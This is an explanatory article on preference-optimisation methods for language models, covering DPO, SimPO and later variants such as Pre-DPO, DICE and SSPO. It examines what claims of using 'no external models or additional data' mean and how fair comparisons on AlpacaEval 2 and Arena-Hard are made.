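# Improving DPO and SimPO without external models or additional data: what counts as a fair comparison in preference-optimisation research

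## DPO, SimPO and the standard experiment

Preference optimisation is a stage of language model training in which developers take pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better and one as worse, and adjust the model to make it more likely to produce text like the better one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method, usually called DPO. A year later, *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) introduced Simple Preference Optimization, which removes one component of DPO and changes how it scores a response.

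Many papers since then have proposed further changes and reported higher benchmark scores than DPO or SimPO. Some also make claims about what the gains required. *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025), for example, reports improvements over both methods "without relying on external models or additional data". Judging such a claim takes some knowledge of how the two methods work and more knowledge of the experiment used to test them, because that experiment uses outside models throughout.

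### Preference pairs and reward models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Researchers work with the logarithm of this product, which is negative and equals the sum of the tokens' log probabilities. A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers train it to answer questions using example prompts with good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning.

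Good answers are expensive to write, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer. The classical route from such judgements to a better model is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first train a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score. Its training data are preference pairs: a prompt *x* with a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. A standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, links scores to choices:

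$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here *r* is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards high scores. A penalty restrains it:

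$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from the start of training. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far two probability distributions differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from the reference model. The penalty matters because a reward model is accurate only on text that resembles its training data, and without the penalty the model in training would soon produce text unlike that data.

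### The DPO loss

DPO does without the separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Its derivation starts from a known result: for any reward *r*, the model that maximises the penalised objective above is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right)$$

The factor *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible response, which makes it very expensive even to estimate. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for the reward instead:

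$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Both responses in a preference pair share a prompt, so *Z*(*x*) is the same for both and drops out of the difference in their rewards. Bradley-Terry needs only that difference. Substituting it gives a loss that contains nothing but two language models and the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

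Each fraction is the probability the trained model gives a response divided by the probability the reference model gives it. The loss falls when the chosen response gains probability relative to the reference and the rejected response loses it. The loss depends only on the difference between the logarithms of the two fractions, so it can also fall while both responses become less likely.

β keeps its old role in a new place. It multiplies the log-ratios, and with a small β the model has to move a long way from the reference before the loss becomes small. Hence the rule of thumb that a small β in DPO allows more drift.

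### The SimPO loss

When a finished model writes an answer, no reference model takes part. Meng and colleagues saw a mismatch here: DPO optimises a ratio to the reference, while generation follows, roughly, the model's own average log-probability per token. In their experiments, only about half of the training pairs had a chosen response with the higher average log-probability after DPO training. SimPO therefore uses that average as the reward:

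$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(a_w - a_l) - \gamma\big)\Big], \qquad a_w = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}, \quad a_l = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}$$

Here $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the averages for the chosen and the rejected response, and β times the average is a response's score. SimPO normalises for length by dividing each response's summed log-probability by its number of tokens, $|y_w|$ or $|y_l|$. Without this, a long response would nearly always score lower than a short one, since every extra token adds a negative number to the sum. The margin γ is the amount by which the chosen response's score must exceed the rejected response's for the pair to count as even.

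β is still a scale for the reward, but there is no longer a reference for it to tie the model to. Its values are not comparable across the two methods either. Meng and colleagues searched DPO's β between 0.01 and 0.1, and used 2.0 or 2.5 for SimPO in their four main settings, because sums over whole responses are far larger than averages per token. What keeps a SimPO model near its origin, on their account, is a small learning rate, a varied dataset and the general robustness of large models. The loss itself has no term for it.

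### One pair through both losses

Take an invented pair in which the chosen response is the longer one. Training has been running for a while.

| | Tokens | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, model in training | Change | Average per token, model in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 50 | −64 | −60 | +4 | −1.2 |
| Rejected | 30 | −28 | −30 | −2 | −1.0 |

For DPO with β = 0.1, the quantity inside σ is 0.1 × (4 − (−2)) = 0.6, which gives σ(0.6) = 0.65 and a loss of 0.44. At the start of training, the trained model and the reference are identical, so both changes are zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69. The loss on this pair has therefore fallen since then. With β = 0.01, the same gap of 6 would reduce the loss only to 0.66, and the gap would have to reach 60 for the loss to fall to 0.44.

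Meng and colleagues chose β = 2 and γ = 1 for one of their Llama 3 settings. With these values, the quantity inside σ in SimPO is 2 × (−1.2) − 2 × (−1.0) − 1 = −1.4, and the loss is 1.62. The chosen response is still less likely per token than the rejected one. Its average log-probability per token would have to be γ/β = 0.5 higher than the rejected response's for σ to reach one half.

So the same pair is mostly settled under DPO and badly wrong under SimPO, and its gradient weights are 0.35 and 0.80 respectively. A good part of the difference comes from the reference model, which gave the chosen response a log-probability 36 lower than the rejected one. The model in training has narrowed that gap to 30, and DPO's loss counts that reduction as progress. Meng and colleagues point out that the reference therefore acts like a separate margin for each pair, whereas SimPO uses one γ for all of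 them.

### The Base and Instruct setups

The loss is only one part of a training run. Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with DPO and seven other methods in two setups, each using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and encouraged other researchers to use the same settings. Later work has adopted them, and Pan and colleagues follow the same plan with smaller Llama and Qwen models.

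In the **Base setup**, researchers fine-tune a base model on UltraChat-200k, a version of the UltraChat dataset, to produce the starting model for preference optimisation. In *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) built UltraChat by having one instance of ChatGPT write the user's turns and another write the answers, and collected about 1.5 million conversations.

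The preference pairs come from UltraFeedback (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a dataset built on 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 each wrote a response. The pool ranged from small open models to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard. GPT-4 then scored the four responses side by side, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. If the draw was uniform, GPT-4 scored one of its own responses for nearly a quarter of the prompts.

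DPO and SimPO train on pairs, so users of the dataset reduce the scores to a chosen and a rejected response. This discards the size of the gap between scores, so a pair scored 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair scored 2 and 3. The model being trained generated none of these responses, because neither Mistral-7B nor Llama-3-8B is in the pool of models that produced them.

The **Instruct setup** skips the fine-tuning and starts from a released chat model, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer has already trained extensively without publishing the details. Meng and colleagues say it is unclear whether these models have had only supervised fine-tuning or full reinforcement learning from human feedback. The researchers create new preference pairs by sampling five responses from the starting model for each UltraFeedback prompt (Pan and colleagues sample six). A reward model scores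 the responses, and the best and worst become the chosen and rejected responses.

This data is close to on-policy, meaning that the responses come from the model being trained. It is not quite on-policy because the researchers generate all the responses once, before training begins, and as training proceeds the model differs from the version that generated them.

The reward model used for labelling varies between papers and even within a single paper. Meng and colleagues first used PairRM. Most reward models score one response at a time, but Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) argued in *LLM-Blender* that good responses often differ too subtly for that. They built a ranker that reads the prompt with two candidate responses and compares them directly. PairRM, a later release from the same project, is small, with 0.4 billion parameters. Its model card describes the training data as six human-preference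 datasets, but GPT-4 produced the scores in one of them, UltraFeedback. GPT-4's preferences therefore indirectly influence the Instruct setup too.

Meng and colleagues later relabelled their Llama 3 responses with ArmoRM, and Pan and colleagues use it throughout their Instruct runs. ArmoRM is about twenty times the size of PairRM. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built it on Llama 3 8B to predict 19 ratings, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second small network weights the ratings according to the prompt, so that safety can dominate for a risky request and matter little for a maths problem. Most of the ratings rise with length, so Wang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the verbosity rating from each one, chosen so that the adjusted rating has zero correlation with the verbosity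 rating on UltraFeedback.

### What AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure

Most of the headline results come from two automatic benchmarks. In both, the trained model answers a fixed list of prompts, a judge model compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, and the score is the trained model's win rate.

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts from five datasets. GPT-4 Turbo (the November 2023 preview) writes the answers that a model's answers are compared with, and also judges which are better. Papers report the raw win rate and a length-controlled (LC) win rate, which *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced because a model could raise its raw score simply by writing more. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), a later paper on preference optimisation, the benchmark fits a logistic regression for each model that predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the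 difference in length between the two answers. The LC win rate is the average predicted preference with the length effect removed. The correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where human users vote, from 0.93 to 0.98.

Methods can rank differently on the two rates. In Meng and colleagues' Mistral Instruct runs, a method called CPO beat DPO on the raw win rate, 28.8% to 24.9%, with answers about 80% longer. DPO led on the LC win rate, 26.8% to 23.8%.

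Arena-Hard v0.1 has 500 prompts, mostly well-defined technical problems. GPT-4 Turbo judges each response against one from an older GPT-4 (version 0314), and the reported win rate is not corrected for length.

The original SimPO results, with UltraFeedback's labels in the Base setup and PairRM's in the Instruct setup, give an idea of the usual scale:

| Setting | LC win rate: start / DPO / SimPO (%) | Arena-Hard: start / DPO / SimPO (%) |
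|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base | 8.4 / 15.1 / 21.5 | 1.3 / 10.4 / 16.6 |
| Mistral Instruct | 17.1 / 26.8 / 32.1 | 12.6 / 16.3 / 21.0 |
| Llama 3 Base | 6.2 / 18.2 / 22.0 | 3.3 / 15.9 / 23.4 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 26.0 / 40.3 / 44.7 | 22.3 / 32.6 / 33.8 |

SimPO beats DPO in every setting, by 3.8 to 6.4 points on the LC win rate. Both of its additions contribute. In the Mistral Base setting, removing length normalisation lowers the LC win rate from 21.5% to 11.9%, and setting γ to zero lowers it to 16.8%. But LC win rates differ more between settings than between the two methods. Llama 3 Instruct scores 26.0% before any preference optimisation, which is higher than Llama 3 Base scores after SimPO.

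Results from different papers are hard to compare even on the same benchmark, because AlpacaEval 2 lets experimenters choose the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. Meng and colleagues used 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 depending on the setting, while *RainbowPO* uses 0.7 for every model.

### Where outside models enter

A model or dataset from elsewhere can come in at six places between the starting model and the final score. The responses in an Instruct run don't come from an outside source, and an ordinary DPO reference model is only a copy of the starting model. Every other cell in the table below contains something the researchers took from someone else, so every run in both setups uses outside models.

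| Point of entry | Base setup | Instruct setup |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | A released base model, fine-tuned on dialogues that ChatGPT wrote | A released chat model with undisclosed training |
| Prompts | UltraFeedback, drawn from six public datasets | The same prompts |
| Responses | A pool of 17 models, GPT-4 among them | The starting model itself |
| Labels | GPT-4's scores | PairRM, trained partly on GPT-4's scores, or ArmoRM |
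| Reference model | DPO: a frozen copy of the starting model. SimPO: none. Pan and colleagues: a model already optimised on the same pairs | The same |
| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 models as opponents | The same |

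## What "no external models or additional data" means and why it is taken as cleaner evidence

A score on AlpacaEval 2 or Arena-Hard depends on much more than the training method. At least seven things go into it:

- the starting model, including whatever training its developer gave it
- the data, meaning the prompts and the responses in the preference pairs
- the labels on those pairs
- compute: training steps, extra models, and any responses generated along the way
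- tuning: how many settings the researchers tried for each method, and which score picked the best one
- the method
- the measurement: the judge model, its version and its random error

Researchers can credit a gain to the method only if the other six factors were equal in both runs, or if further experiments show that the unequal ones made no difference.

Scores for the same model can differ widely between papers, even without preference optimisation. Meng and colleagues measured Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before any preference optimisation, at an LC win rate of 26.0%. *ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reported 33.1% for the same released model, using a different version of AlpacaEval 2's judge. This 7-point gap is larger than SimPO's lead over DPO in any of Meng and colleagues' four settings.

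When a paper introduces a new method and a new resource together, their effects are hard to separate. Suppose researchers combine a new loss with labels from a stronger reward model and score 26%, where DPO with the old labels scores 20%. They have tested only two of the four combinations of loss and labels. From these two results, they can't tell whether DPO with the new labels would have scored 25%, in which case the labels produced nearly all of the gain, or 20%, in which case the new loss was essential.

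This is why readers take "no external models or additional data" as a good sign. If both methods start from the same model and train on the same pairs with the same labels, three of the seven factors are equal, and readers don't have to guess how much a better teacher contributed. The restriction also matters because the judge on these benchmarks is a GPT-4 model. An outside model with similar preferences can raise a method's score by training it to produce responses the judge prefers, whether or not the answers improve. A method that uses no outside model has one fewer way to raise its score like this.

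Methods that use no external models or additional data can still differ in compute, tuning and measurement. Pre-DPO trains one model to serve as the reference for another, which roughly doubles the training. A method can also win because its inventors tried thirty settings for it and only two for the baseline.

### Three readings of the claim

Papers differ in how they word this claim and in what it excludes. Yoon and colleagues claim to need no "auxiliary models or compute", which is stricter than the Pre-DPO claim because it covers compute. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025), which fine-tunes models with reinforcement learning from example answers, reports gains without new human-annotated data. This claim is much looser, since it would allow any number of AI-written labels.

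Taken literally, "no external models" would mean that no outside model was used at any stage. No run in the standard setups meets this condition, including the experiments of Pan and colleagues and of Yoon and colleagues, because outside models supply the labels.

The claim is more useful if it means that the method uses no outside model or data that its baseline lacks. Pan and colleagues meet this condition because DPO, SimPO and Pre-DPO all train on the same pairs within each setting. On this reading, whether a method satisfies the claim depends on the baseline it is compared with.

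Another reading, the fixed-pairs reading, allows a method to use only the starting model and a given set of preference pairs. It excludes new responses and new labels, even if the model being trained produced them. The training runs of Pre-DPO and ConfPO qualify, but several methods presented as independent of outside feedback do not.

Hyperparameter selection makes the fixed-pairs reading harder to satisfy. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) chose β separately for each method and model by its performance on AlpacaEval 2. The final model therefore depends partly on GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts, which were not in the preference pairs. This adds little information compared with tens of thousands of labels, but it favours the method with more settings to choose from.

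So published claims to use no external models or additional data are generally true under the relative reading. Only some are true under the fixed-pairs reading, and none are true under the absolute reading.

### What different methods add

The smallest addition is a changed loss, as in ConfPO, which modifies SimPO's reward to count only the less predictable tokens. For each response, Yoon and colleagues compute the average probability the model gives its tokens and keep only the tokens at or below that average. This keeps about 40% of tokens at the start of training and requires no second model or extra pass through the network.

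ConfPO's LC win rate is higher than SimPO's in all four of the usual settings, by between 0.3 and 2.1 points. Dropping the same proportion of tokens at random makes SimPO worse, so the choice of tokens matters. But the two methods were tuned unequally. Yoon and colleagues retrained SimPO with the hyperparameters from its original paper and gave ConfPO its own, generally with a lower β and a higher γ. Part of a 2-point lead could come from those changes, which would have been easy to check by running SimPO with ConfPO's values.

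Other methods keep the loss and change how much each pair counts. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) uses a metric to grade each pair's quality for the model being trained, then trains with DPO and SimPO. Such a method avoids outside models if it computes the grade from the model's own probabilities, but not if it uses a separate reward model. Pre-DPO also reweights the pairs, but through a reference model trained on those same pairs.

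*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) is a borderline case because it uses no outside model but adds one unlabelled response per prompt to the training set. The reference model generates this response by always picking the most probable next token. The method keeps DPO's usual loss and adds a penalty on this third response whenever the model being trained still assigns a higher probability to the rejected response than to the chosen one.

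Sun reports an LC win rate of 46.35% on Llama 3 Instruct, against 44.01% for SimPO. The paper reports a search over penalty settings for the new method but none for the baselines. It lists the five best settings for Llama 3, ranked by LC win rate on AlpacaEval 2, the same benchmark used for the comparison. The fifth scores 43.52%, which is below SimPO. A lead that depends on picking the best of several settings by test score is weak evidence, even if the method uses no external models or additional data.

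Some methods go further and add text without preference labels. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) introduced one such method, Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization (SSPO), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*. Methods at the far end are built around an outside model. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) scores many responses per prompt with a reward model and recommends using one about two standard deviations below the prompt's mean reward as the rejected response.

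A method that removes the reward model can need other inputs instead. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), the model in training judges its own responses, so it needs no separately trained reward model. But it judges them using reference answers, which somebody has to supply. The judging also takes compute, with 600,000 pairwise comparisons for 60,000 prompts.

| What the method adds | Example | More outside resources than DPO on existing pairs? | Anything beyond the fixed pairs? |
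|---|---|---|---|
| A changed loss | Yoon and colleagues (ConfPO) | No | No |
| Weights or a filter on the pairs | *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* | Only if an outside model supplies the grades | Only if an outside model supplies the grades |
| A reference model trained on the same pairs | Pan and colleagues (Pre-DPO) | No | No |
| The reference model's own responses, unlabelled | Sun | No | Yes |
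| The model's own responses, labelled by its implicit reward | Chen and colleagues (DICE) | No | Yes |
| Unpaired data | Lee and colleagues (SSPO) | Yes | Yes |
| An outside reward model or teacher | *Finding the Sweet Spot* | Yes | Yes |

### DICE: a model that labels its own responses

Chen and colleagues' method, DICE, shows how much can change in a run without outside feedback. Any DPO-trained model can score responses with the implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), which comes from DPO's derivation and requires no further training.

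DICE starts from a DPO-trained model and samples 16 responses for each prompt. The implicit reward ranks them, the best and worst become a new preference pair, and the model goes through DPO again with its current version as the reference. Chen and colleagues ran two rounds. They mixed the new pairs with pairs from the original dataset to limit the damage from wrong labels. The chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones, so they also subtracted a length penalty from the reward, which reduced the difference to 21 characters.

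DICE raised the LC win rate from 12.69% to 20.71% for Zephyr, a Mistral-based model, and from 18.20% to 27.55% for a Llama 3 model. These are gains of about 8 and 9 points over the starting models. Chen and colleagues also continued DPO on the original pairs without any new responses, and the best of these runs reached 13.40% for Zephyr and 22.50% for Llama 3. DICE still beats this baseline by a substantial margin, about 7 points for Zephyr and 5 for Llama 3.

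Much of the gain depends on the length penalty. When Chen and colleagues trained Zephyr for one round on self-labelled pairs alone, its length-controlled win rate was 18.88% with the penalty and 13.32% without it. Without the penalty, the result was no better than that of further DPO training on the old pairs.

Chen and colleagues suspect that a main reason for the gain is that the new responses are closer to on-policy. A test with other losses fits this explanation. They trained Zephyr with DPO and three alternatives, once on the original pairs and once on the first round of DICE's data. The new data helped every time, by 5.6 points for DPO and by 1.0 to 3.7 for the others. So DICE's improvement comes largely from the data. It is useful that the model can generate this data itself, but a method that uses no outside data can still train on different data from its baseline.

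The method also uses more compute, because generating sixteen responses for each of roughly 10,000 prompts makes about 160,000 responses per round, while the runs on the original pairs needed none. Chen and colleagues saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds.

Chen and colleagues tested whether a separately trained reward model would label the responses better than the implicit reward. They trained one on the same UltraFeedback pairs and compared both methods with GPT-4o on 500 pairs of Zephyr's responses. The implicit reward matched GPT-4o's choice 69.8% of the time, the trained reward model 62.4%, and an outside reward model trained on 555,000 preferences 65.6%. With 500 pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the implicit reward's lead over the outside model is only suggestive.

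The lead was also measured on the model's own responses, where the implicit reward may perform best. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) studies why implicit reward models generalise worse than explicit ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that separate reward models, such as ArmoRM, do better across a wider range of tasks when preference data is abundant.

### The case for comparing whole pipelines

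Practitioners might find this restriction odd, because they choose between whole pipelines and want the one that produces the best model for their budget. ArmoRM is free to download. If a method that uses it beats one that doesn't, it makes sense to use the better method, and it hardly matters which component caused the improvement. The standard pipeline already depends on outside models, so forbidding one more looks arbitrary.

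A ban on outside resources can leave out the comparison a practitioner needs, because a method's benefit may shrink once a good resource is available. DICE is valuable compared with continuing to train on stale pairs, but its value over labelling the same 16 responses with ArmoRM is unknown, because Chen and colleagues deliberately excluded outside models from their training comparison.

Researchers can also identify the source of a gain without banning external resources. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) openly uses a public reward model to improve the UltraFeedback dataset, then compares DPO on the original and improved versions, starting from the same model. The run on the improved version produces responses with higher rewards, and because only the data changed, the gain can be attributed to the data. A new loss can be tested in a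 similar way, by giving the baseline the same external resource and measuring how much of the new loss's lead remains.

This argument is mostly right. A fair comparison needs equal resources, and excluding outside resources is just one convenient way to achieve that. But the argument has two weak points. First, good reward models are public and inexpensive for general chat, but many other tasks have none, which is why *Finding the Sweet Spot* lists its dependence on a strong reward model as a limitation. Second, some resources are hard to share with the baseline. DPO can train on better labels without modification, but other resources don't fit into the baseline's loss. Researchers then have to invent a way for the baseline to use them, and they have little incentive to invent a good one.

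### SSPO and the baselines that share its data

Lee and colleagues faced this problem with SSPO, which is meant for situations where preference labels are scarce. It trains on 1% or 10% of UltraFeedback (611 or 6,113 pairs) together with 20,786 single responses from UltraChat, which have no labels or rejected counterparts.

To use the unpaired UltraChat responses, SSPO computes SimPO's reward for the chosen and rejected responses in the labelled pairs and finds the threshold that best separates the two groups. It treats UltraChat responses above the threshold as good and those below it as bad, then trains the model to make the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. The labelled pairs dominate early in training, and the weight then shifts towards the unpaired responses.

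In the main comparison, SSPO looks far better than anything else on Mistral. With 1% of the labels it reaches an LC win rate of 26.7%, while plain DPO reaches 17.0%. But plain DPO never saw the UltraChat responses. Lee and colleagues therefore built two further baselines, DPO+SFT and SimPO+SFT, which add ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same responses to each method's loss:

| Method (Mistral 7B) | Uses the UltraChat responses | LC win rate, 1% of labels | LC win rate, 10% of labels |
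|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | 17.0 | 18.0 |
| SimPO | No | 13.2 | 18.1 |
| DPO+SFT | Yes | 26.5 | 29.5 |
| SimPO+SFT | Yes | 25.1 | 27.3 |
| SSPO | Yes | 26.7 | 30.0 |

SSPO's lead over DPO falls from 9.7 points to 0.2 with 1% of the labels, and from 12.0 points to 0.5 with 10%. On 805 prompts, leads of 0.2 and 0.5 points are too small to establish which method is better. SSPO's lead over DPO+SFT is slightly larger in raw win rate, at 1.1 and 1.2 points. Lee and colleagues conclude that SSPO's advantage comes from extracting preference signals and not merely from the amount of data, but their table supports this only weakly.

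SimPO+SFT is the closer comparison because SSPO uses SimPO's reward. SSPO leads it by 1.6 and 2.7 points, which is a fairer estimate of what the threshold and the changing weights add to plain imitation. For someone choosing a method, DPO+SFT is the relevant comparison because it is simpler than SSPO and scores almost the same.

The extra data also gave SSPO more training. Lee and colleagues used batches of 64, so plain DPO's single pass through 611 pairs took about ten updates. SSPO made two passes through the pairs and the UltraChat responses together, which took about 670 updates, at a learning rate twenty times higher. Lee and colleagues searched over learning rates, but the choice of rate can make little difference in ten updates. Meng and colleagues measured the same Mistral model at 17.1% before any preference optimisation, so plain DPO's 17.0% probably means that training had barely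 changed the model.

The two new baselines probably did not use the UltraChat responses as well as they could have. Lee and colleagues fixed the weight of the supervised term at 1 for both and report no search over it. That weight has a quite different effect in each loss, because SimPO+SFT averages the supervised term over tokens, which puts it on a scale similar to SimPO's own reward, while DPO+SFT sums it. With β at 0.1, the value Lee and colleagues list for DPO, the preference term's gradient at the start of training weights each response's log-probability by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The supervised term weights an UltraChat response's log-probability by 1. As the loss is written, DPO+SFT is mostly further fine-tuning on UltraChat, with a lightly weighted preference term.

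This lopsided baseline nearly ties with SSPO, which suggests that most of the gain came from the UltraChat text. A run with supervised fine-tuning and no preference pairs would have tested this directly. ChatGPT wrote the UltraChat text, so the "unpaired data" is also a teacher model's output.

A flawed matched baseline is still useful if its flaws bias the result in a known direction, as they do here. Better tuning could only have raised DPO+SFT's score and reduced SSPO's lead further. So on Mistral, the only model for which Lee and colleagues report these baselines, at least 9.5 of the 9.7 points came from the additional responses and the longer training that went with them.

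## A claim examined: the Pre-DPO experiments

SSPO's large lead over plain DPO came mostly from text that wasn't used to train the plain DPO model. Pan and colleagues avoided that problem by giving every method in a setting the same starting model, pairs and labels. Compute, tuning and measurement could still confound the comparison, but their 2025 preprint gives enough detail to check much of this.

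### The weight DPO gives each pair

Pre-DPO starts from an observation about DPO's gradient, which determines how each training step changes the model. Let $g_\theta$ be the gap between the log-probabilities that the model in training gives to the chosen and the rejected response:

$$g_\theta = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

Let $g_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the same gap under the reference model. Regrouping the terms of DPO's loss gives, for one pair:

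$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_\theta - g_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) splits the loss in the same way and describes the reference model's part as a constant offset for each example. The reference model never changes during a run, so it contributes only one number per pair, or about 61,000 numbers for UltraFeedback. Researchers could compute these in advance and then delete the model.

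The derivative of −log σ(*z*) is −σ(−*z*), so the chain rule gives the gradient:

$$\nabla \ell = -\beta\,\lambda\,\big(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big), \qquad \lambda = \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_{\mathrm{ref}} - g_\theta)\big)$$

Descending this gradient makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much each pair affects the update. In the earlier invented example, the gap was −36 under the reference model and −30 under the model in training, so with β = 0.1, λ = σ(−0.6) = 0.35.

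In ordinary DPO the reference model is a copy of the starting model, so the two gaps are equal at the first step and λ = σ(0) = 0.5 for every pair, good or bad. From then on, λ falls for pairs whose gap has grown and rises for pairs whose gap has shrunk. Late in training, the pairs with the most weight are the ones the model has failed to learn, and some of those will have wrong labels.

Even this adjustment is slow when β is small. At β = 0.005, the gap on a pair has to grow by 60 before its weight falls from 0.5 to 0.43. Pan and colleagues argue that using the same model as the starting point and the reference uses the data inefficiently and limits performance.

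### Training twice on the same pairs

Their remedy is to use a reference model that already differs from the starting model:

1. Train the starting model on the preference pairs with DPO or SimPO, as usual.
2. Freeze the result and make it the reference model. This is the guiding reference model, or guide.
3. Go back to the original starting model and train it on the same pairs with DPO's loss, measured against the guide.

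The return to the original model in step 3 is essential. If the second round began from the guide, the model in training and its reference would be identical again, and every pair would be back at 0.5. Starting from the original model, each pair's first weight depends on how far the first round moved its gap. Some invented cases show the effect, and how much it depends on β:

| What the first round did to the pair's gap | First weight, β = 0.005 | First weight, β = 0.05 | First weight, β = 0.2 |
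|---|---|---|---|
| Raised it by 60 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Raised it by 10 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Lowered it by 20 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

The guide hardly matters at β = 0.005, but at β = 0.2 the second round begins by almost ignoring the pairs that went the wrong way in the first round. This probably explains why Pan and colleagues found that Pre-DPO generally needs a larger β than DPO. As the model catches up with the guide on a pair, that pair's weight drops back towards 0.5.

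Pre-DPO gives the most weight to the pairs that the model learned easily in the first round. Whether this is a good idea depends on why the other pairs were hard. A pair with the wrong label should get less weight, but a pair whose two responses differ subtly may be among the more useful in the dataset.

HyPO, introduced in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026), makes roughly the opposite choice. It changes DPO only on pairs where the reference model prefers the rejected response. DPO lowers the weight on such a pair as soon as the model does better than the reference, even if the model still prefers the rejected response. The paper calls this premature satisfaction. HyPO replaces the reference's gap with zero on these pairs, which would raise the weight in the invented pair above from 0.35 to σ(0.1 × 30) = 0.95. It therefore adds weight where the starting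 model was wrong, whether or not a first round could fix the error. Both methods are meant to correct the uniform weight of 0.5, but they give more weight to different pairs.

SimPO has no reference model, so "improving SimPO" needs some interpretation. When the guide is trained with SimPO, the first round uses SimPO's loss and the second uses DPO's. The claim is that the two rounds together beat the SimPO round alone, with SimPO itself unchanged.

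### The main results

Pan and colleagues ran Pre-DPO on two model families, Llama3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, each in the Base and Instruct setups, and tried both kinds of guide in each:

| Setting | First round | LC win rate: first round → Pre-DPO (%) | Change | Arena-Hard: first round → Pre-DPO (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B Base | DPO | 10.5 → 12.5 | +2.0 | 10.6 → 11.9 | +1.3 |
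| Llama3.2-3B Base | SimPO | 13.1 → 18.1 | +5.0 | 11.7 → 14.0 | +2.3 |
| Llama3.2-3B Instruct | DPO | 36.3 → 39.3 | +3.0 | 30.6 → 34.7 | +4.1 |
| Llama3.2-3B Instruct | SimPO | 33.8 → 35.0 | +1.2 | 28.1 → 30.0 | +1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Base | DPO | 24.8 → 27.4 | +2.6 | 33.1 → 32.6 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Base | SimPO | 34.7 → 37.2 | +2.5 | 38.1 → 41.6 | +3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | DPO | 52.2 → 53.3 | +1.1 | 62.9 → 68.8 | +5.9 |
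| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | SimPO | 51.7 → 54.6 | +2.9 | 62.4 → 64.5 | +2.1 |

The average gain is 2.5 points on the LC win rate, 2.8 on the raw win rate and 2.6 on Arena-Hard. Only one score fell, the Arena-Hard result for Qwen Base with a DPO guide, and the drop amounts to two or three of the benchmark's 500 prompts. The abstract's claim that the method "consistently improves" performance is therefore very slightly too strong.

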